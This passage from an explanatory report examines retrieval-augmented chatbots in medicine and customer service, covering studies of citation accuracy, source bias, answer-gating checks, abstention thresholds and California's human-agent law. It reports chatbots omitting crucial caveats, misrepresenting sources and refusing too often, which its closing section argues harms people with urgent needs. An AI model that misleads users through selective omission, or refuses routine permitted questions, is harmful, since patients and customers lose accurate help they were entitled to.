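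The models also missed relevant passages and cited irrelevant ones. Questions had an average of 3.5 relevant passages. GPT-4o cited 1.8 of these and 2.6 irrelevant ones, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B cited 1.2 relevant and 1.6 irrelevant passages. Llama also cited sources that weren't among the passages, and the researchers couldn't confirm the existence of 77% of those sources.

With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that were free of factual errors fell from 68% to 62%, and Llama's fell by one point. The paper presents this as a sign that retrieval can make medical answers worse, but GPT-4o's drop amounts to only 12 of 200 answers, which could be chance. The share of individual statements that were correct fell by less than two points for both models. On the full set from which the exam-style questions came, GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 71.1% to 70.5%, while Llama's fell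 from 49.4% to 45.8%. It is safer to conclude that ordinary retrieval didn't help GPT-4o and may have hurt Llama, the weaker model. Retrieval helped much more in KnowMT-Bench, where the index came from the test's own reference documents.

Some errors are easy to trace. When asked whether poison ivy is contagious between people, Llama described the comic-book character Poison Ivy, because the search had returned pages about her. When asked how long this year's flu usually lasts, both models gave the length of the flu season. A chatbot that searches only a hospital's own approved documents would avoid the first mistake but could still make the second.

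The researchers improved the results by training a model on the experts' labels to remove irrelevant passages, and by searching with the answering model's own first answer, much as HyDE does. Together, these changes raised Llama's accuracy by up to 12 points over no retrieval on one exam dataset, and GPT-4o's by up to 6.6 points on the hardest one. GPT-4o didn't gain on the three datasets where it already scored above 85%. The researchers tried six different numbers of passages and these are the best results, so a hospital should expect somewhat smaller gains.

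### How accurate citations can mislead

Kim and colleagues also asked GPT-4o how much Advil, a brand of ibuprofen, is safest to take at one time. It answered 400 mg. Several retrieved studies used 400 mg as the standard adult dose, so anyone checking the passages would have found the number there, but the studies didn't examine which dose was safest.

Wong, Ali and colleagues argue in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (2025) that this weakness is widespread. An answer can match its sources line by line and still give a patient a very different impression than the sources would. To test this, they sent 178 queries to Google's AI Overviews and to Perplexity, another search engine that writes answers with AI. They collected Google's answers on three days and Perplexity's on one. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and the researchers spot-checked its labels and settled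 the doubtful ones.

Some queries concerned 13 diagnoses that are controversial in the medical literature. The researchers searched for each by name, and then for its symptoms in two wordings. Someone who asks about the symptoms assumes that the condition exists. Other queries concerned 28 procedures, such as breast biopsies and hernia repair with mesh. For each, the researchers asked why it is safe, why it is dangerous, and what its complications are.

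| Result | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the dispute when asked for the diagnosis by name | 100% | 100% |
| Mentions the dispute when asked for symptoms | 56% | 69% |
| Overlap of sources between "why safe" and "why dangerous" | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Gives any figures on how common complications are | 4% | 5% |
| Mentions the procedure's benefits when asked about complications | 6% | 10% |

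The problem is clearest in the first two rows. Both systems mentioned the dispute every time someone searched for the diagnosis by name, so they could find it. When someone asked for symptoms, they often listed the symptoms but left out the dispute, even though the sources they cited discussed it. With only 13 diagnoses, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the drop in mentions is too large to dismiss.

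The overlap of sources is the Jaccard similarity, the number of pages that both answers cite divided by the number that at least one of them cites:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If each answer cites seven pages, a similarity of 0.16 means the two answers share about two pages, and 0.31 means about three. A frightened patient and a confident one may therefore read different evidence about the same operation. Even when both answers cited the same page, they used different parts of it. Some of the difference is expected, because any change of wording alters search results and a question about dangers calls for pages about dangers.

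The lack of figures on complications may matter more to patients. A list that includes infection, bleeding and nerve damage reads the same whether these happen to one patient in ten or one in ten thousand. Someone who needs a biopsy could put it off after reading such a list, even though every item on it is true.

Wong and colleagues also describe individual answers that left out a crucial condition. One answer to a person considering a double mastectomy was that many patients choose it to avoid the cancer returning. The cited page said this, but it also said that the operation prevents cancer no better than less invasive surgery, except in high-risk patients with certain genetic mutations. The answer to a question about whether antibiotics cause colon cancer began with "yes", although the studies had found only an association.

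A check that compares each sentence with its source would pass many of these answers because it detects unsupported claims but not omissions. Even a chatbot that only quotes guidelines could quote the symptoms of a disputed condition and omit the sentence about the dispute. A clinic can reduce this risk in its own index by repeating such warnings in every passage on the subject.

One objection is that a search engine should just answer the question, since a patient who asks about complications may already know the benefits and can click on the links for more. Wong and colleagues reply that people tend to look for information that confirms what they already think, and that even people who understand health information well are not fully protected from this. Their reply is convincing for disputed diagnoses, where one extra clause would be enough. It is less clear how much an answer about complications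 should say about benefits.

Another objection is that patients should get only links to trusted websites. The researchers agree that an ordinary search engine is better than the AI answers they tested, but point out that many patients can't understand several technical pages and already use AI instead. They didn't test what patients believed after reading the answers, so the harm they describe is plausible but unmeasured.

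### Newer tests of Google's answers

No one seems to have directly repeated the disputed-diagnosis test on newer systems. The closest evidence on slanted questions is mildly reassuring. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) found no sign that AI Overviews echoed the positive or negative tone of questions about baby care and pregnancy. Google may have improved its system, or these topics may have more settled answers. Tone is also a crude measure, since an answer can list symptoms neutrally without mentioning that the diagnosis is disputed. The audit also found that advice such as "consult a doctor" was rare.

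Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, ran a much larger test in September 2026. They sent Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations. Google showed an AI Overview for 96.4% of them. A classifier compared the Overviews' statements with the pages they cited. After correcting for the classifier's errors, the researchers estimate that the cited pages supported 57% of the statements, plus or minus about 12 percentage points. One Overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, advice that none of the cited pages gave.

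This is far worse than the earlier analysis of AI Overviews, which found one claim in nine unsupported. Agnoli and colleagues' questions were harder, averaging 44 words, and their classifier was stricter than human readers even though they tried to correct for this.

Surprisingly, how well the cited pages supported an answer had almost no correlation with its accuracy (0.01), and AI Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. The model may have generated many answers from its training and then searched for matching pages. Errors in the automatic measurements could also be hiding a weak relationship. Even so, a patient who confirms that a cited page supports one claim learns little about whether the rest of the answer is correct.

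AI Overviews earned only 38% of the available points on the physicians' criteria, but even HealthBench's own "ideal" answers earned only about 47% when Mandarapu and Kunkunuru graded them with other AI judges. The criteria require more than most short answers can contain, and most of the points that AI Overviews lost on accuracy and completeness were for missing content. More worryingly, AI Overviews made at least one false or harmful claim that physicians had specifically named as one to avoid in 22% of the 2,065 questions with such claims. But they advised care with the right urgency in 95% of the emergency questions.

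### Bias in the sources

A chatbot can also cite a poor source accurately. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) checked 761,495 citations that ten AI models produced while answering questions from online forums on subjects such as medicine, law and programming. In 31% of cases the answer misrepresented the page, and in 27% the page was an unsuitable type of source for the subject, such as a personal blog on a medical question. For most of the models, the share of unsuitable sources was nearly twice as high in high-stakes fields as in other fields.

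The models that reported their sources faithfully often did not choose good ones. Claude Haiku misrepresented only 12% of its sources, but 30% of its sources were unsuitable. GPT-5 misrepresented 42%, but only 8% were unsuitable. A test that measures only whether citations match their sources would therefore rank Claude Haiku far ahead of GPT-5, even though it chose unsuitable sources more often. Models from the same company cited similar kinds of sources, which suggests that the search system affects the choice of sources more than the model does.

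Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a November 2026 study in which researchers asked six chatbots about stem cell treatment for autism, Alzheimer's disease and cerebral palsy. Typical questions were "Are stem cells good for autism?" and "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" The researchers ran 540 queries from five cities and collected 5,025 links.

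Of these links, 23.4% led to businesses that sell treatments, 49.1% to research institutions, 11.9% to news media, 9.7% to community organizations, and 3.7% to government and other public bodies. The chatbots differed greatly in how often they linked to sellers.

| Chatbot | Links to for-profit providers |
|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
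| Grok | 0.8% |

Many of these businesses make unsupported claims about their treatments, according to Jeremy Snyder, the study's lead author. A chatbot that repeats such a claim and links to the clinic's page cites its source accurately, but a parent may not realize that the source profits from the answer. The study counted links, so it can't show how often the chatbots repeated false claims or whether anyone bought a treatment.

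Search marketing seems to be part of the cause. About 17% of the links to sellers led to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a behavioural therapy for autism, although none of the questions asked about it. The researchers believe that these clinics wrote pages about stem cells only to appear in related searches. In May 2024, *Google AI overviews on stem cells are a bust so far* (2024) had already criticised AI Overviews for relying on the websites of clinics selling unproven treatments, and said that Google's ordinary search had ranked such clinics too highly for years.

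A chatbot that searches only approved pages, like the prototype built on the British health service's website, can't cite a stem cell clinic unless someone adds the clinic's page to the index. This is a strong argument for a closed knowledge base in health care. Restricting the sources doesn't help when the chatbot belongs to a private clinic, because the approved pages may well be the clinic's own advertising.

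### Tools for clinicians

Doctors use different tools from patients and ask different questions. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI answer clinical questions from medical literature and are meant for professionals, who can recognize many errors. Two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether such tools outperform general-purpose models.

The first started as a preprint by Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, and appeared in Nature Medicine in June 2026. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the main scores. On licensing exam questions, Gemini reached 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. On HealthBench, GPT reached 88.0%, while the two clinical tools scored just over 61% and 62%. (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru found that the HealthBench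 scores must come from an easier version of the test with fewer criteria, because GPT-5.2 earned only 46.5% on the full one.)

One objection to these results is that general-purpose models may have seen the public test questions and answers in training. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the researchers added 100 questions based on doctors' real queries after criticism from peer reviewers, with 12 physicians as judges. The general-purpose models again performed better. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, but the researchers stand by their study and their disclosures.

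*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. In the study, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers in their own specialty without knowing which system had written them. For accuracy, the table shows how often physicians preferred a system's answer minus how often they preferred its rival's.

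| System | Accuracy preference |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 points |

This study used more real questions and far more judges, and it matched judges to questions by specialty. But OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed the evaluation, and about half of those already had an account with the company. OpenEvidence also led among physicians without an account and on questions from HealthBench, though by smaller margins.

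The ratings are also more like impressions than fact-checks. Physicians took a median of about two minutes to compare two answers on five qualities, which left little time to look anything up. OpenEvidence had its largest lead, 39 points, on the quality of its sources, but physicians in this main comparison saw the answers without citations and could judge the sources only from any mention of them in the text.

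Neither study isolates the effect of retrieval. Feng and colleagues let the general-purpose models search the web, so they compared search systems as well as models. Searching well-chosen literature should help more with doctors' own questions, which often concern recent trials or the details of a guideline, than with exam questions, which favour models that retain more from their training. This may explain part of the disagreement between the studies, but the general-purpose models also did better on the 100 real queries in the Nature Medicine study.

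Good results with doctors are also weak evidence of how well chatbots serve patients. BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) reports that half of the answers five popular chatbots gave to evidence-based questions were "somewhat" or "highly" problematic. Joel Selanikio, a pediatrician whom Spichak interviewed, gets better answers from OpenEvidence than from general-purpose models but thinks it would be "crazy" to follow every recommendation for every patient. Most patients lack the training to decide which recommendations to ignore.

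## Checks before the answer reaches the user

Customers and patients often can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so the chatbot's owner has to catch wrong answers before they reach the user. The table lists five checks in the order they run.

| Check | Input | Decision | How it fails | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Each page in the knowledge base | Keep, correct or remove the page | Nobody notices that a rule has changed | Staff time |
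| Evidence gate | The question and the retrieved passages | Answer, search again or stop | A related or outdated passage gets through | A short delay and some lost answers |
| Approved wording | The question and a stock of fixed answers or guideline lines | Which text to show | The user gets the wrong text, word for word | Longer or less flexible answers |
| Claim check | The draft answer and the passages | Send, rewrite or withhold the answer | It misses omissions and errors in the source | At least one more model call |
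| Handover | The chance that the answer is right, and the harm if it isn't | Answer, or pass the question to a person | The system is overconfident | Staff time and waiting |

### Keeping documents current

The later checks all rely on the knowledge base, so they can't detect a mistake in it. Each page therefore needs an employee responsible for correcting or removing it when the rule changes.

Suppose 1,000 people a year ask an airline about bereavement fares, and the airline changes the rule once, at a random time. If it reviews its pages once a year, the old text stays up for six months on average and misleads about 500 people. If whoever changes the rule must also update the page within a week, the old text misleads at most about 19 people.

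Regular reviews can still catch changes that someone forgot to pass on, but they take a lot of time. Reviewing each of Wix's 6,221 help articles for 15 minutes a year would take 1,555 hours, nearly a full-time job. A company could check pages about refunds, prices or medicines every few months and the rest less often. It could also give each page an expiry date, after which the search would ignore the page until its owner confirmed it. If an owner was late, the chatbot would lose some correct answers.

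Software can make an index easy to update. *Evidence-Gated Bilingual RAG for Reliable Consumer Banking Search* (Rayyan, Abdelmonem and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system for the National Bank of Egypt's website that filters out near-duplicate pages and reprocesses only passages whose text has changed. But this kind of software can't detect when an unchanged page needs updating.

### Testing the evidence

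An evidence gate judges the retrieved passages before the model writes anything. The one in the Egyptian bank's search has three possible outcomes:

- **Answer:** the top result concerns the kind of service the customer asked about, and the gate's confidence score is at least 0.42.
- **Related mismatch:** the system is very sure what the customer wants, but the top result concerns a different service.
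- **No answer:** the search found nothing, the confidence score is too low, or the top result fails the remaining checks.

The customer gets an answer only in the first case, and otherwise gets a message that there isn't one. The confidence score is mainly a weighted sum of six signals, such as the top result's search score and whether the results belong to the same category.

Rayyan and colleagues tested the gate on 220 questions, 127 in Arabic and 93 in English. It let 214 through and stopped six. Nobody checked whether it was right to stop those six, so it is unknown how many wrong answers it blocked and how many good ones.

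For 210 of the questions, the researchers had marked the page that should contain the answer, and for 39 of these that page was missing from the top five results. The gate stopped only six questions in total, so at least 33 of the 39 got through. Some of those 33 may have had an answer on another page, but a gate that stops so few failed searches probably prevents few wrong answers. It can't have blocked many good answers either.

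The system as a whole ranked the marked page first for 79% of questions, compared with 50% for ordinary hybrid search with a reranker. That gain came from better filtering and ranking, because a gate can't move a page up the list. The gain may be smaller on new questions, since all 220 test questions were rewordings of 22 reference questions that had helped shape the system's rules.

A second test ran the whole process on the 22 reference questions and four questions that had no answer. The system correctly declined to answer those four. It answered 14 of the 22 reference questions with full support and the right source. It took 17 seconds on average.

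Chen and colleagues built a more demanding gate, called RINSE, and tested it on pairs of evidence sets. One question was when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. In one set, a passage names the director and another gives his year of birth, which is enough to answer the question. The other set replaces the second passage with one about the film's award, so it is still on topic but lacks the answer. RINSE checks whether the passages cover each part of the question, whether any of them offers an answer, and whether a small language model classifies them as sufficient when it reads them together.

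Across six datasets, RINSE scored the sufficient set of passages higher than the insufficient one in an average of 83.7% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A leading commercial model asked whether the evidence was enough reached 78.4%. RINSE takes 36.5 milliseconds per question, so it adds little delay. But a live question comes with only one set of passages, so a company has to choose its own threshold for a sufficient score. RINSE also doesn't check whether the evidence is current, so it would pass an outdated refund rule.

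A test that is too easy can make a gate look better than it is. On one of Chen and colleagues' datasets, a count of words shared with the question, weighted by rarity, picked the right set in 94% of pairs because the substituted passages had so little in common with the question. A company should test its gate with near misses, such as the warranty for a similar washing machine.

Another option is to train the answering model itself to abstain. *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) does this by showing a model the same question with supporting passages, conflicting passages and passages that offer no support. The trained models abstained when retrieval missed the relevant passages, with no measurable loss of accuracy on questions they could answer. How to handle partly relevant evidence remains unsolved, though, and a company would have to repeat the training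 with each new model.

### Fixed answers and generated answers

A company can avoid invented wording by letting the chatbot choose only from answers that an employee has approved. Chatbots commonly worked this way before large language models. *Walert* (Pathiyan Cherumanal, Magnossão de Paula and colleagues, 2024) compared this approach with answers generated by a large language model, for a university chatbot that told prospective students about computer science degrees.

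The fixed version matched each question to an entry in a list of frequently asked questions and returned the stored answer. The generated version retrieved one, three or five passages, by keyword or embedding search, and had a small language model write an answer. The test had 84 questions with a known answer in the list, 12 whose answer had to be inferred from one or more passages, and 10 that the list couldn't answer. For the generated version, the table gives the range over all six settings.

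| Questions | Measure | Fixed | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer | Word overlap with the reference | 67% | 18–24% |
| Inferred answer | Word overlap with the reference | 6% | 11–19% |
| No answer | Share recognized as unanswerable | 80% | 0–20% |

The first row exaggerates the advantage of fixed answers because responses were scored against the stored answer itself, so even a good paraphrase scored lower than a correct match, which got a perfect score. The fixed version found the right entry for 64% of the known questions and gave the wrong stored answer or none for the other 36%. The best embedding search ranked the right passage first for 69%.

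The last row comes from a ten-question test with Falcon-7B, a 2023 model far weaker than current ones. Models in the more recent tests abstain much more often, though still unreliably. The middle row reflects a lasting limit of fixed answers, which cover only what someone thought of in advance.

Companies can combine fixed answers with generated ones. An airline's lawyers could approve a fixed answer on bereavement fares, and a clinic's pharmacist could approve one on methotrexate doses, while a model writes the answers to less risky questions. The chatbot could still choose the wrong fixed answer, so its choices need testing too.

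### Quoting guidelines line by line

Quoting a source is more flexible than giving fixed answers, and the model still doesn't choose the words. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for hospital staff. A model picks the guideline that best fits the question. Software numbers the guideline's lines, the model replies with the numbers of the relevant ones, and the software prints those lines. The model doesn't write the text that the doctor reads, so it can't change a dose.

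The researchers compared this with three other methods. In the first, the model copied out the relevant sentences itself. In the second, it copied the smallest sufficient set and labelled each sentence as an answer, a required detail or safety-critical information. In the third, one model drafted an answer from memory, and a second searched the guidelines for sentences that supported, corrected or added to the draft.

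The tests used 96 questions on short acute-care guidelines from University College London Hospital, 50 on longer cancer guidelines from Somerset, and 500 on long national guidelines from NICE. The table gives word precision, which falls when the output has extra text, and word recall, which falls when the output leaves text out. The model was GPT-OSS-120B for the two hospital sets and DeepSeek-V3 for the NICE set.

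| Method | London: precision | London: recall | Somerset: precision | Somerset: recall | NICE: precision | NICE: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy sentences | 79% | 83% | 42% | 53% | 64% | 86% |
| Copy with safety labels | 74% | 80% | 41% | 49% | 42% | 86% |
| Select line numbers | 54% | 94% | 23% | 57% | 28% | 89% |
| Draft first, then find support | 42% | 87% | 12% | 64% | 25% | 90% |

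Line selection had the highest recall on the short London guidelines, and drafting first had the highest recall on the longer ones. The draft probably helps the second model find the right place in a long text. Both methods returned much more text that wasn't in the reference. On the London questions, line selection produced 109 words on average, compared with 45 for copying.

The instructions probably account for much of this difference. Ive and colleagues told the model to select as many relevant lines as possible, including any it was unsure about, when it gave line numbers, but to use as few sentences as it needed when it copied text. A model told to copy generously might have had similar recall. The real advantage of line numbers is that the program guarantees exact wording, while a model can make mistakes when copying.

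Three clinicians who co-wrote the paper then rated the London answers from two of the methods. Line selection had no major omissions in 96 answers; the clinicians rated 60 just right and found major additions in six. Copying with safety labels had 16 major omissions, although the researchers had designed it to keep safety-critical sentences. Asking for the smallest safe set seems to have made the model leave out too much.

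For a doctor, an overlong answer is usually better than one that omits a warning, but a patient might find it harder to pick out what matters. The study doesn't compare line selection with a model that rewrites the guideline in its own words, so it can't show how many errors quotation prevents.

Quoting a source accurately doesn't help if the source is wrong or outdated. The researchers told the model to choose exactly one guideline, even if none fitted well, so this step has no option to return nothing. The London set has guidelines on both hypokalaemia (too little potassium) and hyperkalaemia (too much). If the model confused them, the doctor would get accurate quotations about the opposite problem. If a hospital has changed a dose but not its guideline, the system will quote the old dose. Airbnb's check that every quotation occurs in the cited article has the same weakness.

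Some information is also hard to quote. One answer about when a patient with a kidney stone could go home left out the limits on the stone's size and position because they were in a separate table.

### Checking each claim

When a model writes in its own words, a second program can compare each claim with the retrieved passages. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) sorts answers by whether the passages support them, contradict them or are insufficient to justify them, and sends only supported answers to the user.

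SURE-RAG combines its assessments of all the retrieved passages, because a checker that looks at one passage at a time can miss that some of the evidence is absent. For example, an airline's chatbot might answer that customers can reclaim the airport taxes on a Saver ticket within 12 months. That answer needs two of the airline's pages, one stating that Saver tickets are non-refundable and one giving the 12-month limit for non-refundable tickets. If the search found only the second page, the evidence would be insufficient. If the chatbot answered 24 months instead, the second page would contradict it.

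On a test made by removing evidence or altering answers, SURE-RAG scored 91 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 73 for GPT-4o as a judge. But when it let through only the 30% of answers with its highest confidence scores, 16% of those lacked support. On a separate collection of hallucinated answers, SURE-RAG scored 33 at finding the bad answers, while GPT-4o scored 74. A company should therefore test a claim checker on mistakes its own chatbot has made.

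The Egyptian bank's system also checks claims. If an answer is unsupported, the model rewrites it under stricter instructions, and if the rewrite is also unsupported, the system abstains. In the 26-question test, an automatic judge still rated one of the 22 answers as unsupported and five as only partly supported. The judge was the same model that wrote the answers, so it may have missed errors that another model or a person would find.

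Checkers can also flag good answers by mistake. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are unsupported, and a checker flags 80% of those and 5% of the good answers. It flags 40 unsupported answers and about 48 good ones, so more than half of the answers it holds back were fine. Rewriting flagged answers before resorting to withholding them can save some.

### When to answer

Whether the chatbot should answer depends on how likely it is to be right and how much harm a wrong answer would do. Let p be the probability that the answer is right, B the benefit if it is, and L the loss if it is wrong. H is the burden of a handover (staff time and the user's wait) minus the value of the answer the user eventually gets.

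Answering is worth pB − (1 − p)L on average, and a handover is worth −H. The chatbot should answer only if

pB − (1 − p)L > −H

Adding L to both sides gives p(B + L) > L − H, so the condition is

p > (L − H) / (B + L)

With B = 5 and H = 6, a loss L of 100 gives a threshold of 94/105 = 0.895, which allows about one error in ten answers. A loss of 10,000 gives 9,994/10,005 = 0.999, or about one error in a thousand. If L is below H, as it might be for a question about opening hours, the chatbot should always answer.

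The formula also covers mistakes by human agents, and a company that ignores them will hand over too many questions. If agents get 1% of such questions wrong, a loss of 10,000 adds about 100 to the cost of a handover. H is then 106 and the threshold falls to 0.989, so the chatbot may be wrong about ten times as often as it could be if agents made no mistakes.

The system tested in *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) was right 52.6% of the time when it answered every question. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose to 62.0% when it skipped the fifth it was least confident about, and to 78.0% when it skipped half. The table applies these rates to 1,000 questions, with B = 5, H = 6 and every skipped question going to a person.

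| Share answered | Right | Wrong | Handed over | Net value if L = 20 | Net value if L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 526 | 474 | 0 | −6,850 | −44,770 |
| 80% | 496 | 304 | 200 | −4,800 | −29,120 |
| 50% | 390 | 110 | 500 | −3,250 | −12,050 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | −6,000 | −6,000 |

With a loss of 20, answering half of the questions is the best of these options. With a loss of 100, the company would do better to switch the chatbot off. The test deliberately included misleading evidence, so a well-kept help centre should get better results. Abstention becomes less efficient as the chatbot skips more questions. Skipping the first 200 questions removes 170 wrong answers and 30 right ones, while skipping the next 300 removes 194 wrong answers and 106 right ones.

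*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compares systems using an equivalent score. With a threshold of τ, a right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong answer loses τ, and abstaining scores zero. A system therefore scores above zero only if the share of its answers that are right exceeds τ.

To find out whether a gate stops the right questions, a company needs to know what the chatbot would have answered. *I-CALM* (2026) has the model give its best guess after each abstention and measures the share of wrong answers that abstention intercepts. In the table's example, abstaining on half of the questions intercepts 77% of the wrong answers but also loses 26% of the right ones. The same procedure would have shown whether the Egyptian bank's gate should have stopped its six questions.

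### Calibrated probabilities and rare errors

The threshold is useful only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers to which the system gives a 90% chance of being right are right. Suppose a wrong answer causes a loss of 100, and the chatbot gives an answer a 95% chance of being right. It answers, because 95% is above the threshold of 0.895. If only 85% of such answers are right, the average loss per answer is 10.75, compared with 6 for a handover.

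Rayyan and colleagues state that their confidence score is not a calibrated probability, so an answer that scores 0.42, their threshold, doesn't necessarily have a 42% chance of being right. A company can turn such a score into a probability by having people check past answers and recording how often the answers in each score range were right. It would have to repeat this after changing the model, the index or the prompt.

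Checking a very low error rate takes many more cases. If a chatbot's true error rate is e, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent answers is (1 − e)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, a company needs an n for which 0.999ⁿ is at most 0.05:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

The test needs about 3,000 answers without a single error, or about 4,740 in total if one is wrong. Checking 3,000 answers at five minutes each takes 250 hours. Only answers that the chatbot would have sent count, so if it hands over half of all questions, the test needs about 6,000 questions.

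Even a good chatbot can easily fail this test. One that averages one mistake per 2,000 answers, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of giving 2,995 answers without a mistake. At one mistake per 10,000 answers, the chance rises to 74%.

The tests described here are far too small to support such claims. One found no major omissions in 96 guideline answers, but the true rate could still be up to 3%. The Egyptian bank's system correctly abstained in all four test cases, but a system that fails to abstain half of the time could get the same result. On biomedical questions, *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that abstaining when confidence is low often halved the error rate, which is useful but still leaves it far above one in a thousand. When a wrong answer could kill someone, a hospital currently has little basis for letting a chatbot answer freely, and should use approved text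 or a clinician instead.

### California's right to a human agent

From 1 January 2027, a California law will require businesses with more than $500 million in yearly US revenue to give customers in the state a simple way to request a human agent during regular business hours, including within a chatbot (CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026). The business must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to offer a specific appointment within one business day.

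Once an agent has answered, the company must try not to keep the customer waiting for more than 15 minutes at a time or an hour in total. The company may not present a chatbot as a human, and must disclose that the customer is talking to a chatbot if a reasonable person would probably be misled. Fines are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so customers can't sue under it.

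The law requires a chatbot to hand over to a person when the customer asks, not when its evidence is weak. Someone in Moffatt's position, who has just received a clear and plausible answer, has no reason to ask. The law mostly helps people whose chatbot refuses to answer, misunderstands them or repeats itself. It does little for patients, because hospitals are exempt for nearly all communication about care, appointments and bills.

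The time limits were the most disputed part. An earlier version of the bill required an agent within five minutes. CalChamber (2026), which led a coalition of businesses against the bill, argued that rigid limits would rush agents and cause more errors. The final law's longer limits and good-faith standard partly address this objection, but a company with too few agents could still meet the limits by rushing them.

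The law may also change the products that companies buy. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building handover into their AI products. Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes, so its customers don't pay for both the software and the employee on the same conversation.

### The harm from refusing too often

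A refusal can hurt people too. Someone who asks about a missed dose at two in the morning may not be able to reach a clinician until the next day. If the chatbot refuses to answer, they might guess, or ask a general-purpose chatbot that doesn't use the clinic's documents. *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), an analysis of the California bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, acknowledges that chatbots answer large numbers of routine questions quickly, cheaply and at any hour. It also warns that an endless loop of automated replies is especially harmful to people with urgent problems involving health care, debts or disputed payments. A strict gate could create more of these loops if nobody is available to take over.

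Handovers also slow down everyone else in the queue. Suppose a help centre has 2,000 conversations a day, and a stricter gate raises the share handed to staff from 10% to 15%. At ten minutes each, the 100 extra cases take about 17 hours a day, the work of at least two more employees. If the company doesn't hire them, customers with serious problems wait behind people whose questions the chatbot could have answered.

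A company can avoid many refusals without accepting more wrong answers. It can set a separate threshold for each kind of question, so that a question about opening hours doesn't have to meet the same threshold as one about a dose. It can have the chatbot ask for a missing model number before refusing to answer. The chatbot can also give a partial answer. If an airline's baggage page doesn't mention surfboards, the chatbot can state the general 23 kg limit, say that it found no rule for surfboards, and offer to connect the customer with an agent.

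In an emergency, such as when a patient describes sudden weakness on one side, waiting for a handover could be as dangerous as a wrong answer. A fixed message telling the patient to call an ambulance doesn't depend on what the search finds, so no check should hold it back.
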